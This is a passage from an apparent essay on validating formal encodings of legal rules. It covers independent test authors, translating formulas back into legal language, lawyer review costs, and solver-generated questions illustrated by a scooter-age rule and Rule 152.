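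One check is to have someone else write the tests from the official text, without seeing the formula. Suppose a library has 1,000 rules, and authors and testers each misread 5% of them independently. The authors misread 50 rules, and the testers share the misreading for only two or three of these. If the tests cover the disputed points, they expose the other 47 or 48 errors. They also raise false alarms about 47 or 48 rules that the authors understood and the testers didn't, so somebody has to resolve about 95 disagreements.

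A separate tester helps less when a norm is easy to misread, because the tester may independently make the same mistake as the author, as some of Knight and Leveson's students did. A tester with a different background, such as a lawyer who has never seen the program, may help more than another engineer.

Lawyers can review the rule itself if they can read it. *VERAFI* (2025) describes a method developed at Amazon that stores a plain-language version beside each formal rule. In the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, Abidi and Libal go further and propose converting legal text into structured templates, then into logic, and then back into legal language for a lawyer to compare with the original. They demonstrate this on an excerpt from the EU's data protection law, but don't measure how many errors it catches.

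Translating back would help with the scooter rule, because a lawyer would see "over 18" where the original says "18 or over". It could fail with Rule 152, because the AND formula might come back as "pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars", which matches the official wording and is just as ambiguous. A template would have to say "all of the following" or "any of the following" to show which reading was chosen.

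*Legal linguistic templates and the tension between legal knowledge representation and reasoning* (2023) sets the demanding standard that a lawyer who reviews a formalisation should be able to take responsibility for it. Such review takes time, and Feng and colleagues spent about 140 hours, or 36 minutes a rule, developing, collecting and evaluating their nine sets of rules, although that work included much more than legal review. A lawyer's involvement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the bankruptcy tools in Escher and colleagues' study showed.

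Asking lawyers about cases instead of formulas could make better use of their time. A solver can reduce the difference between two versions to one question, such as whether an 18-year-old may rent a scooter. For Rule 152, the question could be whether a driver must slow down when children are walking between parked cars and there is no cyclist. A lawyer could answer without learning logic, and the library could keep the answer as a test for every later version.

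This works only where two versions differ, so a solver cannot flag a mistake that every version shares. Lawyers may also disagree about how to resolve a difference. Bhuiyan and colleagues note that under Australia's constitution only the courts can interpret a traffic rule authoritatively, so in a borderline case even a careful reviewer is predicting what a court would decide.
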